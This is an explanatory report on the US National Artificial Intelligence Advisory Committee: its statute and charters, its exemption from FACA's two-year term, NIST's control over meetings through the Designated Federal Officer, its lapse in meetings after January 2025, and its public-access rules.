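# The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee: its charter, its administration by NIST and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

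## What is the committee, and what do the law and its charter say?

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of experts, most of them from outside government, that advises the President on artificial intelligence. Congress required it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defense authorization act. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, who serve without pay. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, staffs the committee and pays its costs. No official has to act on the committee's recommendations.

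The committee's rules come from three sources: the section of the 2020 Act that created it; the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs panels of outsiders that advise the executive branch; and a charter that the Commerce Department writes and files. Only Congress can change the two Acts, but Commerce can rewrite the charter within their limits, as it did in 2024.

### The founding section

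Section 5104 of the 2020 Act orders the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee after consulting six other officials: the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the secretaries of defense, energy and state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The section appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, at title 15, section 9414. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, which is part of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

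The "Initiative" in these names is the federal program that the 2020 Act set up. Its four purposes are to keep the United States in the lead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare the workforce, and to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Congress listed thirteen subjects for the committee's advice. Seven of them concern the Initiative as a government program:

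- its progress against its own metrics
- its strategic plan
- the balance of its activities and funding
- its management and coordination
- whether it needs updating
- whether it deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues
- how its resources could improve government operations such as health care and disaster recovery

The other six are broader and cover American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science (including progress toward artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work), effects on workers, cooperation with allies, accountability and legal rights, and the spread of opportunity across urban, Tribal and rural regions.

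The committee advises on "matters related to the Initiative", and all thirteen listed subjects fall under that phrase. Congress introduced the list with the word "including", so members may also take up other subjects if they can connect them to the Initiative. This will rarely be hard, because the Initiative's four purposes are so broad.

The section also requires the committee's chairperson to create a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. The subcommittee covers bias (facial recognition in particular), data security, ways for police and security agencies to adopt AI without abusing it, and legal standards for privacy, civil rights and disability rights. The committee must report on all of this to the President and ten congressional committees at least once every three years.

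Congress wanted the first report within a year of the law's enactment, by 1 January 2022, but the committee still had no members on that date. NIST (2021) called for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, on 8 September 2021. Commerce announced the same day that it had established the committee, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. The announcement was slightly premature, because a Commerce official did not sign the charter until 13 September, and FACA bars an advisory committee from doing anything until its agency has filed a charter.

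The Department of Commerce named the committee's first 27 members on 14 April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI as chair and James Manyika of Google as vice chair, with other members from Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, several universities and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions. The committee first met on 4 May 2022, sixteen months after the Act became law.

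### What FACA demands

FACA grew out of complaints that federal advisory panels had multiplied and that agencies ran them inconsistently and out of public view. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), traces the law to a House committee's 1970 report. The committee found that agencies used such panels so widely that the government needed a single policy on when to create them and how to run them. In 1972 a Senate committee argued that if the public cannot see what a panel does, its members may sway officials in ways that do not serve the public interest.

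The Act applies to a group when Congress, the President or an agency has set it up to obtain its advice, or when the President or an agency actually manages or controls it. The group must also have at least one member who is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. A group that meets these conditions is covered whether it is called a "committee", a "task force" or a "council". Agencies reported 1,021 such groups in fiscal year 2023.

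FACA does not cover bodies made up entirely of federal employees, so officials from different agencies can meet to plan AI policy without a charter, public notice or open meetings. The 2020 Act uses both exempt and covered bodies. An Interagency Committee of federal agencies sets the Initiative's metrics and maintains its strategic plan, and the advisory committee, which is subject to FACA, reviews the results.

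Officials can also hear from outsiders without triggering the Act. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government, lists the exclusions in its rule, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025). They include roundtables and listening sessions at which officials want each person's own opinion rather than a collective recommendation. A cabinet secretary who invites five AI executives to lunch and asks what each of them thinks has not created an advisory committee. If the five start meeting regularly and drafting joint recommendations, the secretary may well have created one.

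The Act sets several main requirements for the groups it covers. A group may only advise, and federal officials must make the final decision on anything it recommends. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and in the work the group has to do. Congress addressed balance for this committee in section 5104, which requires perspectives from universities, companies, federal laboratories and civil society groups, including civil rights and disability rights organizations. Meetings and records must be open to the public, with exceptions. A government employee, the Designated Federal Officer (DFO), must call or approve each meeting and attend it. The agency must file a charter before the group does any work.

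GSA sets the detailed requirements by regulation, and on 16 December 2025 it replaced the whole text of its rule. In *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration’s Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), the agency said it was cutting language no statute required and increasing accountability for how advisory committees operate. The new text now governs the committee, although Commerce wrote both of the committee's charters under older versions.

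### Two charters

A charter is a short document that must state the group's name and legal authority, its duties, the office it advises, the agency that supports it, its estimated cost, how often it will meet and how long it will last. The agency files the charter with its own head, the congressional committees that oversee the agency, the Library of Congress and GSA. The 2025 rule adds the White House budget office to the list.

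The charter matters a good deal for this committee because Congress left so much out of section 5104. The section does not address the number of members, the length of their terms, the budget, the frequency of meetings or the choice of a chairperson, and it does not mention NIST. Commerce settled these points in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* of 2021 and changed several of them in the 2024 charter.

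| | 2021 charter | 2024 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 13 September 2021 | Signed 12 September 2024, filed the next day |
| Life of the charter | Three years from filing | Four years from filing |
| Estimated yearly operating cost | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Estimated staff (full-time equivalents) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Number of members | At least 9 | 9 to 35 |
| Length of terms | Three years | Generally three years; one or two at the Secretary's discretion |
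| Chairperson's tenure | Two years, which the Secretary may alter | Up to two years, which the Secretary may alter |
| Members serve at the Secretary's discretion | No general statement; a second term is at the Secretary's discretion | Stated for all members |

The operating estimate, which covers travel, meetings and contractors, rose two and a half times, while the staff estimate rose by a third. Both figures are forecasts of what NIST will spend, and NIST has not promised to spend that much. Congress has not set the money aside for the committee.

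Under both charters, a member who has served two terms in a row must wait a year before a third. In 2021 two terms meant six years. The 2024 charter applies the limit "regardless of the length" of the terms, so a member whom the Secretary appoints twice for one year has to leave after two years. Commerce said the short terms were meant to stagger appointments so that the whole membership does not turn over at once. Short terms also let a Secretary reshape the committee sooner.

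The 2024 charter put in writing that members "serve at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce," which is probably a smaller shift of power than it appears. Under GSA's current rule, members of every advisory committee serve at the pleasure of the appointing official unless a statute or other founding authority provides otherwise, and section 5104 gives this committee's members no protection against removal.

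Most of the other terms are the same in both charters, including the thirteen duties and the minimum of two meetings a year. The Secretary still picks the chairperson and vice chairperson, and NIST still provides support through its Information Technology Laboratory and its director's office. Commerce dropped the long-past deadline for the first report and added that members may meet by telephone or video.

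### Why the committee does not expire

Section 14 of FACA sets a two-year term for most advisory committees. Congress reorganized the Act in December 2022, and this provision is now section 1013 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. How the provision applies to the committee depends on its exact wording, which contains two separate requirements.

Under subsection (a), an advisory committee ends two years after it is established unless the President or the responsible official renews it or, if an act of Congress established it, the law sets a different duration. Under subsection (b), a committee established by an act of Congress must file a new charter at the end of each two-year period after the date of that act, and until it does, it may do nothing except prepare and file the charter. The committee's founding law is dated 1 January 2021, so it would have had to file new charters at the start of 2023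 and 2025, and would have to file the next at the start of 2027.

Section 5104(h) exempts the committee from all of section 14 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it neither ends automatically after two years nor has to refile its charter every two years. Congress has also used a narrower exemption. Stuessy and Marchsteiner quote the statute for an agricultural advisory council on greenhouse gas programs, which sets aside only section 14(a)(2), the automatic ending. As worded, that statute lets the council continue past its first two years but still requires it to refile its charter every two years. Congress gave the AI committee the broader exemption, as it had for the National Quantum Initiative Advisory Committee.

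Section 5104(h) exempts the committee from section 1013(b)(2), which requires committees created by Congress to renew their charters every two years. Official guidance can suggest otherwise. Stuessy and Marchsteiner write that every committee under FACA must renew its charter every two years or cease operations, which is right as a general rule but does not account for this exemption. Commerce has evidently read the law as exempting the committee from the start, since it gave the committee a three-year charter in 2021 and cited the exemption in the same paragraph.

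The committee still needs a charter. The sentence of section 5104(h) that grants the exemption also requires the Secretary to charter the committee in accordance with FACA. The exemption does not cover section 1008(c) of FACA, which bans committees from meeting without a charter. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Charters*, a guidance page for agencies, applies that ban to every type of committee, including those that a statute requires.

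Both charters describe the committee's duration as "Continuing", but the next paragraph of each sets a date for the charter's own expiry. Section 14 did not require Commerce to choose three years for the first charter or four for the second. The 2021 charter could not have expired before 13 September 2024, three years after its signature, and Commerce filed the second charter that day, so there was no gap. The present charter expires on 13 September 2028, four years after that filing, unless someone with the proper authority renews or ends it earlier.

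There is no sign of a later charter or an amendment. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee's official web page, carries no notice of either as of its update on 22 July 2026, though NIST was still inviting nominations there. Since December 2025, GSA has required agencies to post charter amendments on a committee's website if it has one, so a recent amendment should appear there. The lack of a notice is weaker evidence about 2025, before the rule took effect. NIST did add to the page that members may also have to advise on topics from America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy program. This addition broadens the description of the committee's work but does not amend the charter.

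If Commerce let the charter lapse in 2028, the committee would still exist, because the statute requiring it would still be in force, but it could not meet or adopt a recommendation until the agency had a new charter in place. GSA calls a statutory committee of indefinite duration with no approved charter "administratively inactive". A Secretary who allowed this would be neglecting an instruction from Congress, which wrote that the Secretary "shall charter" the committee.

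### Why an executive order cannot abolish it

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and it has to stay within the statutes Congress has passed. When Congress requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish a committee, only a new law can remove that requirement, so the President cannot cancel it by executive order.

Under GSA's rule, a committee is non-discretionary when a statute or a presidential directive requires it, and eCFR defines its termination as "beyond the legal discretion of an agency head". A committee is discretionary when an agency created it under its own general powers, or when Congress authorized the agency to create it but did not require it. An agency can close a discretionary committee, but before creating one it must consult GSA, explain in writing why the committee is essential and publish that explanation.

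The rule allows "the President or agency head as applicable" to end an advisory committee early once it has served its purpose or has stopped serving it. Given the words "as applicable" and the definition of a non-discretionary committee, this passage cannot let the Secretary of Commerce close a committee that a statute requires, and a regulation could not override the statute in any case.

Presidents have generally worked within this limit. Bill Clinton in 1993 and Donald Trump in 2019 each ordered agencies to eliminate at least a third of their discretionary advisory committees. For statutory committees that are no longer useful, the White House budget office encourages agencies to help draft legislation for Congress. The limit covers many committees, since statutes required 58 percent of those that agencies reported in 2023.

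An agency can end an advisory committee that it created itself, as GSA did with its committee on AI in purchasing. In 2022 GSA's administrator created the GSA Acquisition Policy Federal Advisory Committee (GAP FAC) to advise on government purchasing, starting with sustainability. In 2024 GSA renewed it and, as ExecutiveGov's *GSA calling for nominees to advisory council on emerging technology use* reported, sought 10 to 30 members to advise on using AI and other new technologies in federal buying. The new group had held little more than preliminary meetings when, on 19 February 2025, President Trump signed the order "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy". The order ended several advisory committees by name and directed officials to find other unnecessary ones. Six days later, GAP FAC members learned by email that the acting administrator had terminated the committee.

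No act of Congress required the GAP FAC, so GSA could end it by email. GSA's *Acquisition Policy Federal Advisory Committee Charter* (2022) calls the panel "a discretionary advisory committee" that the administrator was establishing under agency authority, and GSA (2022) used the same words in a Federal Register notice that October. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*, which interviewed two former members, wrongly described the panel as statutory and noted that a president cannot terminate such a committee. Had the panel been statutory, its closure would have been unlawful, and the AI committee at Commerce would have had reason to worry.

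The Secretary of Commerce cannot abolish the committee. An administration that wanted to do so would have to persuade Congress to repeal or amend section 5104. Stopping the committee's work is much easier, because the same law leaves the Commerce Department in control of its staff, its budget and when it meets.

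## How does NIST run the committee, and is it still meeting?

NIST runs the committee mainly through one of its employees, the Designated Federal Officer (DFO). The members cannot lawfully hold a meeting without the DFO. The last meeting for which there is good evidence was on 28 January 2025. In November 2026 NIST had no further meeting scheduled, although it was inviting nominations for new members.

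### The Designated Federal Officer

Under both charters, NIST's director appoints the DFO from the staff of its Information Technology Laboratory. The 2024 charter also allows several alternates, who stand in when the DFO is unavailable.

The DFO's most important power is deciding whether the committee meets. FACA in the U.S. Code (2024) allows an advisory committee to meet only if a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. Under NIST's 2024 charter, the DFO consults the chairperson about regular meetings, and the President or the DFO can ask for extra ones. The members cannot call a meeting themselves.

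Under FACA, the committee cannot meet without the Designated Federal Officer (DFO), so a meeting must stop if the DFO leaves. The DFO may also adjourn any meeting after deciding that this is in the public interest. Neither FACA nor the charter defines the public interest for this purpose or gives members a way to appeal. The DFO can also chair the meeting if the President so directs.

Commerce gave the DFO more control over the agenda than FACA requires. A federal officer must approve the agendas of most advisory committees, but FACA exempts those that advise the President, as this one does, and GSA repeats the exemption in its rule. Commerce nevertheless wrote into both charters that the DFO will "prepare and approve all meeting agendas". The exemption does not appear to forbid this, but Commerce could instead give the chairperson control of the agenda without a change in the law.

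Under GSA's rule in the eCFR, members may gather to do research or settle logistics, provided they do not deliberate. They can debate or vote on a draft recommendation only at a meeting that the DFO has called or approved. Members who met on their own could publish a statement as private citizens, but it would not be the committee's advice.

NIST, rather than the committee's members, decides whether to create working groups and any subcommittees beyond the one on law enforcement that Congress required. NIST's director may appoint outside experts to help, but they cannot vote or join in deliberations.

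In its September 2021 call for nominations, NIST named Melissa Banner as DFO, Alicia Chambers as committee liaison officer, and Elham Tabassi, the laboratory's chief of staff, as the contact for questions. Banner was still DFO when NIST announced the October 2022 meeting. Cheryl Gendron held the post by December 2024, according to NIST's notice of the January 2025 meeting. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) lists Melissa Taylor as the committee's program manager.

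### The plan to hire a contractor

In July 2022 NIST announced that it wanted outside help with supporting the committee. It intended to negotiate a contract, without competition, with the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centers. NIST's *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* set out seven tasks for the year from 15 September 2022:

1. Research topics at the request of the committee, its working groups or its subcommittee.
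2. Draft the committee's reports, including the advice and recommendations in them.
3. Prepare fact sheets or memos before meetings.
4. Attend meetings and turn the conclusions into an outline for an interim report.
5. Write the interim report once the committee had approved the outline.
6. If NIST wanted it, send the interim report to a technical review board and help the government draft a request for public comment.
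7. Finalize the report for the committee's approval.

NIST wrote that it chose IDA because IDA could handle confidential material, had no conflict of interest and combined scientific with policy expertise. It added that no private company could do the work "in the timeline stipulated by Congress". This last reason was weak. FedScoop's *Institute for Defense Analyses expected to support National AI Advisory Committee* pointed out that the deadline for the first report had passed before the committee had any members. Companies had until 4 August to argue for a competition.

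The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that follows the committee closely, objected to the use of a private contractor. In a letter of 28 October 2022, it asked the committee either to justify the decision or to have the members write their own report. It had already complained that the committee had given no justification as of 13 October. That complaint was only partly fair, because NIST had explained why it preferred IDA to other contractors. But NIST had not explained why a contractor should draft the recommendations of a panel that Congress had created for its members' expertise. CAIDP asked for a formal response by 11 November and records no answer on this point.

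NIST was entitled to pay for this help. Both charters include "contract support" in the estimated operating cost, GSA's current rule counts contractors as committee staff, and FACA does not require members to draft their own reports. The members would also have kept a real check on the work, since they were to approve the outline, the interim report and the final version. But the contractor would have answered to NIST, and its drafts had to be in a format acceptable to the NIST official who managed the contract. Someone who drafts a report for busy volunteers also usually has a good deal of influence over the final version.

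It is unclear whether NIST signed the contract. The notice announced only an intention to negotiate, and no record of an award has surfaced. In at least two other notices, NIST asked which small businesses could do almost the same work and said it might hold a competition. Intelligence Community News' *NIST seeks AI committee support* dates one of these requests to 26 August, with replies due on 6 September, but gives no year. So NIST may have reconsidered its plan three weeks after the deadline for responses on IDA, or been looking for a contractor in a later year.

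The charter only estimates costs, but agencies report each committee's actual spending to GSA, which publishes the data through a database and a dashboard, *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Data*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked the database entries of 11 committees for fiscal years 2017 and 2018, before this committee existed, and found that about 29 percent of the cost entries did not match the agencies' and committees' own records. Since December 2025, GSA's rule has also said that agencies should post each committee's expenditures on their websites every year and justify each one. NIST gives no spending figures on the committee's page.

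### Advice about NIST's own programs

NIST manages the committee, but the committee reports to the White House. Most advisory committees report to the agency that manages them. NIST's *Sources Sought Notice*, one of its requests for contractors, describes this arrangement as "an atypical reporting structure".

This arrangement was awkward when the committee gave advice about NIST's own programs, because a NIST employee prepared the agendas and NIST had an interest in what the committee told the President. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), a list of the committee's output, includes two clear cases. In October 2023 the committee issued a recommendation on the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In December 2023 it issued another on the AI Safety Institute, a new NIST unit for testing advanced AI systems.

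There is no evidence that NIST shaped this advice. The titles of the two documents are about how to implement the programs, not whether to have them, but a committee under no pressure might well have done the same. Influence over an agenda is also hard to detect from outside, because the minutes would not show that a DFO had left a topic off.

The requests for contractors contain the closest thing to a warning sign. One listed all thirteen of the committee's statutory subjects as research topics, but the *Sources Sought Notice* left out four: whether the National AI Initiative needs updating, how the Initiative balances its activities and funding, whether its strategic plan is working and how well officials manage it. On these subjects, the committee would be judging the government's own performance. NIST also changed how the Initiative's progress would be measured. Congress had told the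 committee to use metrics set by an interagency committee, while the contractor was to use agreed criteria identified by either the members or NIST's experts. Commerce's AI spending is part of the Initiative's budget, so NIST's experts could have helped choose the measures for a program in which their department had a stake.

This is weak evidence of interference, because the four subjects remained among the committee's duties, the research list was not exhaustive, and NIST may have planned to cover those subjects with its own staff. But it does show how an agency could narrow a committee's work through an ordinary purchasing document, without changing the charter or refusing a meeting.

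GAO reported that the agencies and committees it examined used various practices to prevent inappropriate influence, such as limiting members' contact with agency officials outside meetings. GSA's rule requires every agency head to have procedures that protect a committee's independent judgment. Commerce may have such procedures for this committee, but neither charter includes them.

### How a report reaches the President and Congress

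A recommendation may begin in a working group or the law enforcement subcommittee, but the full committee has to deliberate and agree on it before it goes to NIST, the Secretary or the White House. The committee needs a quorum to do this, which is a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, or half if the committee has an even number of members.

Congress wrote in section 5104 that the committee itself "shall submit" its required reports. Commerce added a step in both charters, which state that the committee's report "will be administratively delivered" through the Secretary of Commerce.

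The word "administratively" suggests that the Secretary only passes the report on, and the charter gives the Secretary no power to edit it or hold it back. The charter also sets no deadline for delivery, so a Secretary could delay sending a report. Its contents would be hard to keep secret, since the committee votes in open meetings. For instance, NIST posted the draft on its website before the January 2025 vote. But publishing a report does not count as submitting it to the President, and submission has a legal consequence.

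### Does the President have to answer?

FACA defines a "Presidential advisory committee" as an advisory committee that advises the President. GSA's definition covers any committee that Congress has authorized to advise the President. This committee meets both definitions, even though NIST administers it, because Section 5104 requires it to advise the President.

Because of this status, section 1005(b) of title 5 requires the President or a delegate to report to Congress within one year after such a committee submits a public report to the President. The President may reject all of the advice, but the report to Congress must give "either proposals for action or reasons for inaction" on each set of recommendations.

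The committee published its first annual report in May 2023. If Commerce delivered it to the President that month, the White House's response was due by May 2024. NIST doesn't mention a response on the committee's page or in its list of the committee's work. The White House may not have responded, but it would have sent any response to Congress, and NIST might have had no reason to list it. Other advisory committees may have the same problem. GAO found that better public reporting could make it easier for Congress and the public to see how agencies respond to advisory committees.

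It is also unclear who was responsible for the answer. President Jimmy Carter delegated almost all of the President's functions under FACA to the head of GSA in a 1977 executive order, and the order's wording appears to cover this duty. Under GSA's current rule, however, the charter should name whoever is responsible for the answer, "if appropriate". The 2024 charter, which Commerce wrote before GSA adopted that rule, did not name anyone.

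### From frequent meetings to none

The committee met twice in 2022, in May and October, which is the minimum its charter sets for a year. CAIDP lists three more meetings in the first half of 2023, the last over three days in June. The pace of work then rose, and between May 2023 and April 2024, its second year, the committee met in public or produced a document in at least eight of the twelve months. By January 2025 NIST listed 19 sets of recommendations from the committee and 14 other documents, such as findings, statements and summaries of proceedings.

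NIST announced a one-hour online meeting for 12 December 2024 and another online meeting for 28 January 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office. It first scheduled three hours for the January meeting, including briefings from outside experts. By 24 January it had cut the agenda to one hour, with fifty minutes for the members to discuss and vote on a single report advising the new administration.

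The committee's members approved the report, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. The report covered ten policy areas and recommended, among other things, fully staffing and funding the National AI Initiative Office, which the committee also advises. The members wrote that they looked forward to meeting with the administration.

No later meeting is known. In November 2026, the committee's NIST page still carried the notice "No meetings are scheduled at this time." The page lists only upcoming meetings, so one could have taken place in the meantime, but it would have required a notice in the Federal Register, normally at least seven days ahead.

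If there was no such meeting, the committee has missed its minimum, though the date of the first failure depends on how the years are counted. By calendar year, it met only once in 2025. Counting from the filing of the present charter in September 2024, it reached the minimum in the first year, provided that the December session went ahead as planned, and held no meetings in the second. The charter says the committee "will meet at least twice each year", which reads like a commitment, although NIST could reply that the sentence appears under the heading "Estimated Number and Frequency of Meetings" and is therefore a forecast. The members could not have met the minimum on their own, since only the DFO or an alternate can call or approve a meeting.

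The three-yearly report is a firmer obligation because Congress put it in the statute. The first was published in May 2023, about sixteen months after its deadline of 1 January 2022. The second was due at the start of 2025 if the three years run from that deadline, or by May 2026 if they run from the first report's publication.

The January 2025 report may have satisfied this requirement. The statute requires findings on both the Initiative and law enforcement, and the report included law enforcement among its ten subjects. But the statute also requires delivery to the ten congressional committees. The members addressed the report to the incoming administration, and it is not clear that Commerce sent it to Congress. If the report counts, the next is due in early 2028. If it does not, and no other report has gone to Congress since, the advisory committee's report is overdue.

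The U.S. Department of Commerce has not treated the committee as closed. It ended fourteen of its discretionary advisory committees on 28 February 2025 and marks them as terminated in its *Federal Advisory Committees* list, but the AI committee remains on the list without that mark. NIST also sought members for the committee in 2025 through its *Request for Nominations for Members to Serve*, a joint call for ten advisory committees.

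NIST also sent out a bulletin seeking nominations for the committee and its law enforcement subcommittee. The bulletin, like NIST's website, cited the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and it listed AI infrastructure and international AI diplomacy among the subjects members might have to advise on. This suggests that officials had at least considered giving the committee new work.

The committee may need new appointments before it can do any of this. The first members' terms would have ended in April 2025 unless the Secretary reappointed them. NIST no longer lists the current members on the committee's page and asks people who want the list to email.

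## What must the committee do in public?

The committee must announce its meetings in advance, debate and vote in public, keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect its papers. Members can do their research and most of their drafting in private. The law enforcement subcommittee could probably have met in private too, although NIST opened at least one of its meetings to the public.

### One meeting, from notice to minutes

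NIST scheduled a committee meeting for 10 October 2024 in La Jolla, California, and online. It announced the meeting in the Federal Register on 23 September, 17 days ahead. GSA's rule at the time required at least 15 days' notice, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?* (2024).

The notice gave the time and place, the DFO's contact details and a summary of the agenda: working group updates, debate on draft documents, a briefing from the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and a discussion of the report the committee was planning for the presidential transition. Anyone who registered could watch online, and a limited number could attend in person.

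NIST set aside about ten minutes of the five-hour meeting for public comments. It warned that speakers might get two minutes each, which would leave room for about five people. Written comments on the agenda were due by 5 p.m. on 8 October, though people could write to the committee at any time. NIST treated every emailed comment as a public document and refused any that came with a request for confidentiality.

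GSA's current rule allows anyone to file a written statement with an advisory committee, but people may speak at a meeting only if the agency's guidelines permit it. The rule does not require committee members to reply. CAIDP reports that the public submitted more than 20 questions during one open meeting and that the committee answered none of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) quotes GSA's 2001 view that FACA "is not a public participation statute".

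Officials can close all or part of a meeting only under one of the ten exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The DFO must cite an exemption in a request to the head of the agency, who must approve the closure in writing before the agency publishes the meeting notice. The notice must give the reasons for the closure. A committee that holds closed sessions must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. These requirements did not apply to the October 2024 meeting because NIST opened all of it to the public.

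The committee must keep detailed minutes of each meeting. They must list who attended, including any members of the public who made statements, describe each matter discussed and how the committee resolved it, and include copies of every document the committee received, issued or approved. The chairperson must certify their accuracy within 90 days of the meeting. For the October meeting, the deadline was 8 January 2025, almost four weeks after the date NIST had set for the committee's next meeting. The Congressional Research Service points out that GSA's guidance does not require an agency to publish the minutes of one meeting before the next.

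FACA also gives the public access to a committee's papers. CAIDP's *Transparency Project* (2022) quotes the provision, which covers reports, transcripts, working papers, drafts, studies and other documents made available to the committee or prepared for it. The agency must keep them available for inspection and copying in one office for as long as the committee exists. It may withhold material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on access to government records, but it cannot make people file a FOIA request to see the rest.

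FACA does not require an agency to put these papers online. GSA's rule only recommends it, stating that agencies "should" post minutes, agendas and meeting materials on a committee's website. An agency can therefore comply with the Act while leaving most of the public with no easy way to read the papers.

### Seven days' notice instead of fifteen

The 15-day rule no longer applies. GSA had kept the rule in April 2024, in the first update to its advisory committee regulation since 2001. GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes* describes that update as a way to increase transparency and public access.

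A year later, under the Trump administration, the agency announced that it would revise the rule again. GSA's *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision* (2025) cited three of the President's executive orders and the aim of reducing burdens on agencies. The revision took effect on 16 December 2025. An acting administrator had approved it, but a less senior official had issued it. In January 2026 the new head of GSA, Edward Forst, ratified it as a precaution against lawsuits, according to GSA's *Updating the FMR To Align With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2026).

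GSA cut the minimum notice for meetings to seven calendar days. An agency head can give less notice in exceptional circumstances if the notice explains why. For the October 2024 meeting, the public had 15 days after the notice to submit written comments. If NIST now gave only the minimum notice and kept its comment deadline of two days before the meeting, the public would have five days. GSA encourages agencies to announce meetings as early as possible.

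The revision kept the requirements for open meetings and certified minutes, as well as the rule on when a subcommittee has to meet in public. That rule has the same wording as in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies apply to subcommittee meetings?* (2024).

### What members can do in private

Members can meet to do research without public notice. GSA's 2001 rule also let them meet this way to "draft position papers" for the committee, but the current rule omits that phrase.

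Drafting can still be done in private because GSA exempts subcommittees. A group counts as a subcommittee if it sends its work to an advisory committee rather than directly to the government. The committee's working groups appear to fit this definition, so their members can research and debate a draft in private. GSA explained in 2001 that FACA applies to advisory committees, and that a group reporting only to a parent committee is not one.

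The exemption does not apply if the parent committee will adopt a subcommittee's advice "without further deliberations". In that case, the subcommittee itself has to follow the rules on notice, open meetings and minutes. This stops an agency from holding the real debate in a private group and having the full committee simply approve the result. But GSA does not define how much deliberation is enough, so a short discussion before a vote might satisfy the rule.

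According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics also argue that agencies could combine email with the exception for preparatory work to conduct a committee's business out of public view. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in government procedure, proposed letting committees deliberate in a moderated online forum that the public could read. Nobody had adopted the idea by October 2023.

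### Whom does the law enforcement subcommittee advise?

In section 5104, Congress directed the law enforcement subcommittee to advise the President. In the charter, Commerce added that the subcommittee does so "through the Committee". The subcommittee accepted this arrangement, describing its advice in its first-year report (NAIAC, 2024) as recommendations "that will be considered by the full NAIAC".

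Those three words probably exempt the subcommittee from FACA's open-meeting rules. FACA's definition of an advisory committee includes subcommittees established to advise the President, and the sentence in section 5104, read alone, seems to describe one. Under the charter, however, the subcommittee reports only to its parent committee, so GSA's exemption applies.

Commerce's reading is reasonable, because Congress called the group a subcommittee, told the committee's chairperson to create it and made the full committee responsible for reporting on law enforcement. But a charter cannot override a statute, and someone who wanted to attend a closed meeting could argue that Congress had authorized the subcommittee to advise the President directly.

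NIST itself seems to have been unsure whether FACA's procedures applied to the subcommittee. It opened the subcommittee's online meeting of 5 April 2024 to the public, and NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record the DFO, Cheryl Gendron, confirming that the subcommittee was operating under FACA. But NIST published the meeting notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee; Law Enforcement Subcommittee* (2024), only 11 days before the meeting. If FACA's procedures did apply, that was four days short of the required 15, and NIST did not explain why.

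The notice also did not cite FACA, although NIST cited it three weeks later when it announced the full committee's May meeting. Most likely, NIST chose to open the subcommittee's meeting and Gendron's statement was imprecise. If so, NIST could close the subcommittee's later meetings without needing an exemption.

Even this open meeting gave the public little chance to take part. One viewer emailed during the session to say that the chat and question features were disabled, and asked whether the proposals would cover intelligence agencies. According to the minutes, the subcommittee reviewed the comment after the meeting, when its members had already voted.

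### From the subcommittee to the White House

One recommendation from that meeting, on testing police AI tools under real working conditions, shows how the reporting line works. Before the vote, subcommittee members visited the Miami police, where one of them, Armando Aguilar, was assistant chief. They could do this without public notice because they were gathering facts. The subcommittee's chair, Jane Bambauer, told FedScoop that she had expected resistance to testing but that the department had found it "wasn't onerous".

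On 5 April, with three members absent, the other six unanimously approved several recommendations and a checklist for field tests. They set aside an option that would have required local police to run field tests without explicitly funding the tests. The public could follow this debate only because NIST had opened the meeting.

The full committee then took five months to finish the document. NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) listed the draft for 2 May. The committee took it up again on 22 July and passed the recommendations with edits. On 4 September it voted on the findings. NAIAC's agenda for that day allowed ten minutes for the vote and updates from six groups. The vote was unanimous, according to MeriTalk's *White House Set to Receive AI Testing Recommendations for Law Enforcement* (2024), and the document could then go to the White House.

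NIST posted drafts on its website, including one the subcommittee prepared in July for the full committee to review. NAIAC marked that draft "pre-decisional/deliberative", a label agencies often use for papers they may withhold under FOIA. NIST still linked to it from the September agenda, so viewers could read what the members were voting on.

The subcommittee approved two other proposals on 5 April. The full committee issued one of them in May, which would have police agencies publish yearly summaries of their use of high-risk AI. The other would have the federal government help states build collections of police body-camera footage for independent researchers to study. It was on the full committee's agendas in May and July, but it is missing from NIST's list of the committee's published work as of January 2025. The committee may have rejected it or never finished it.

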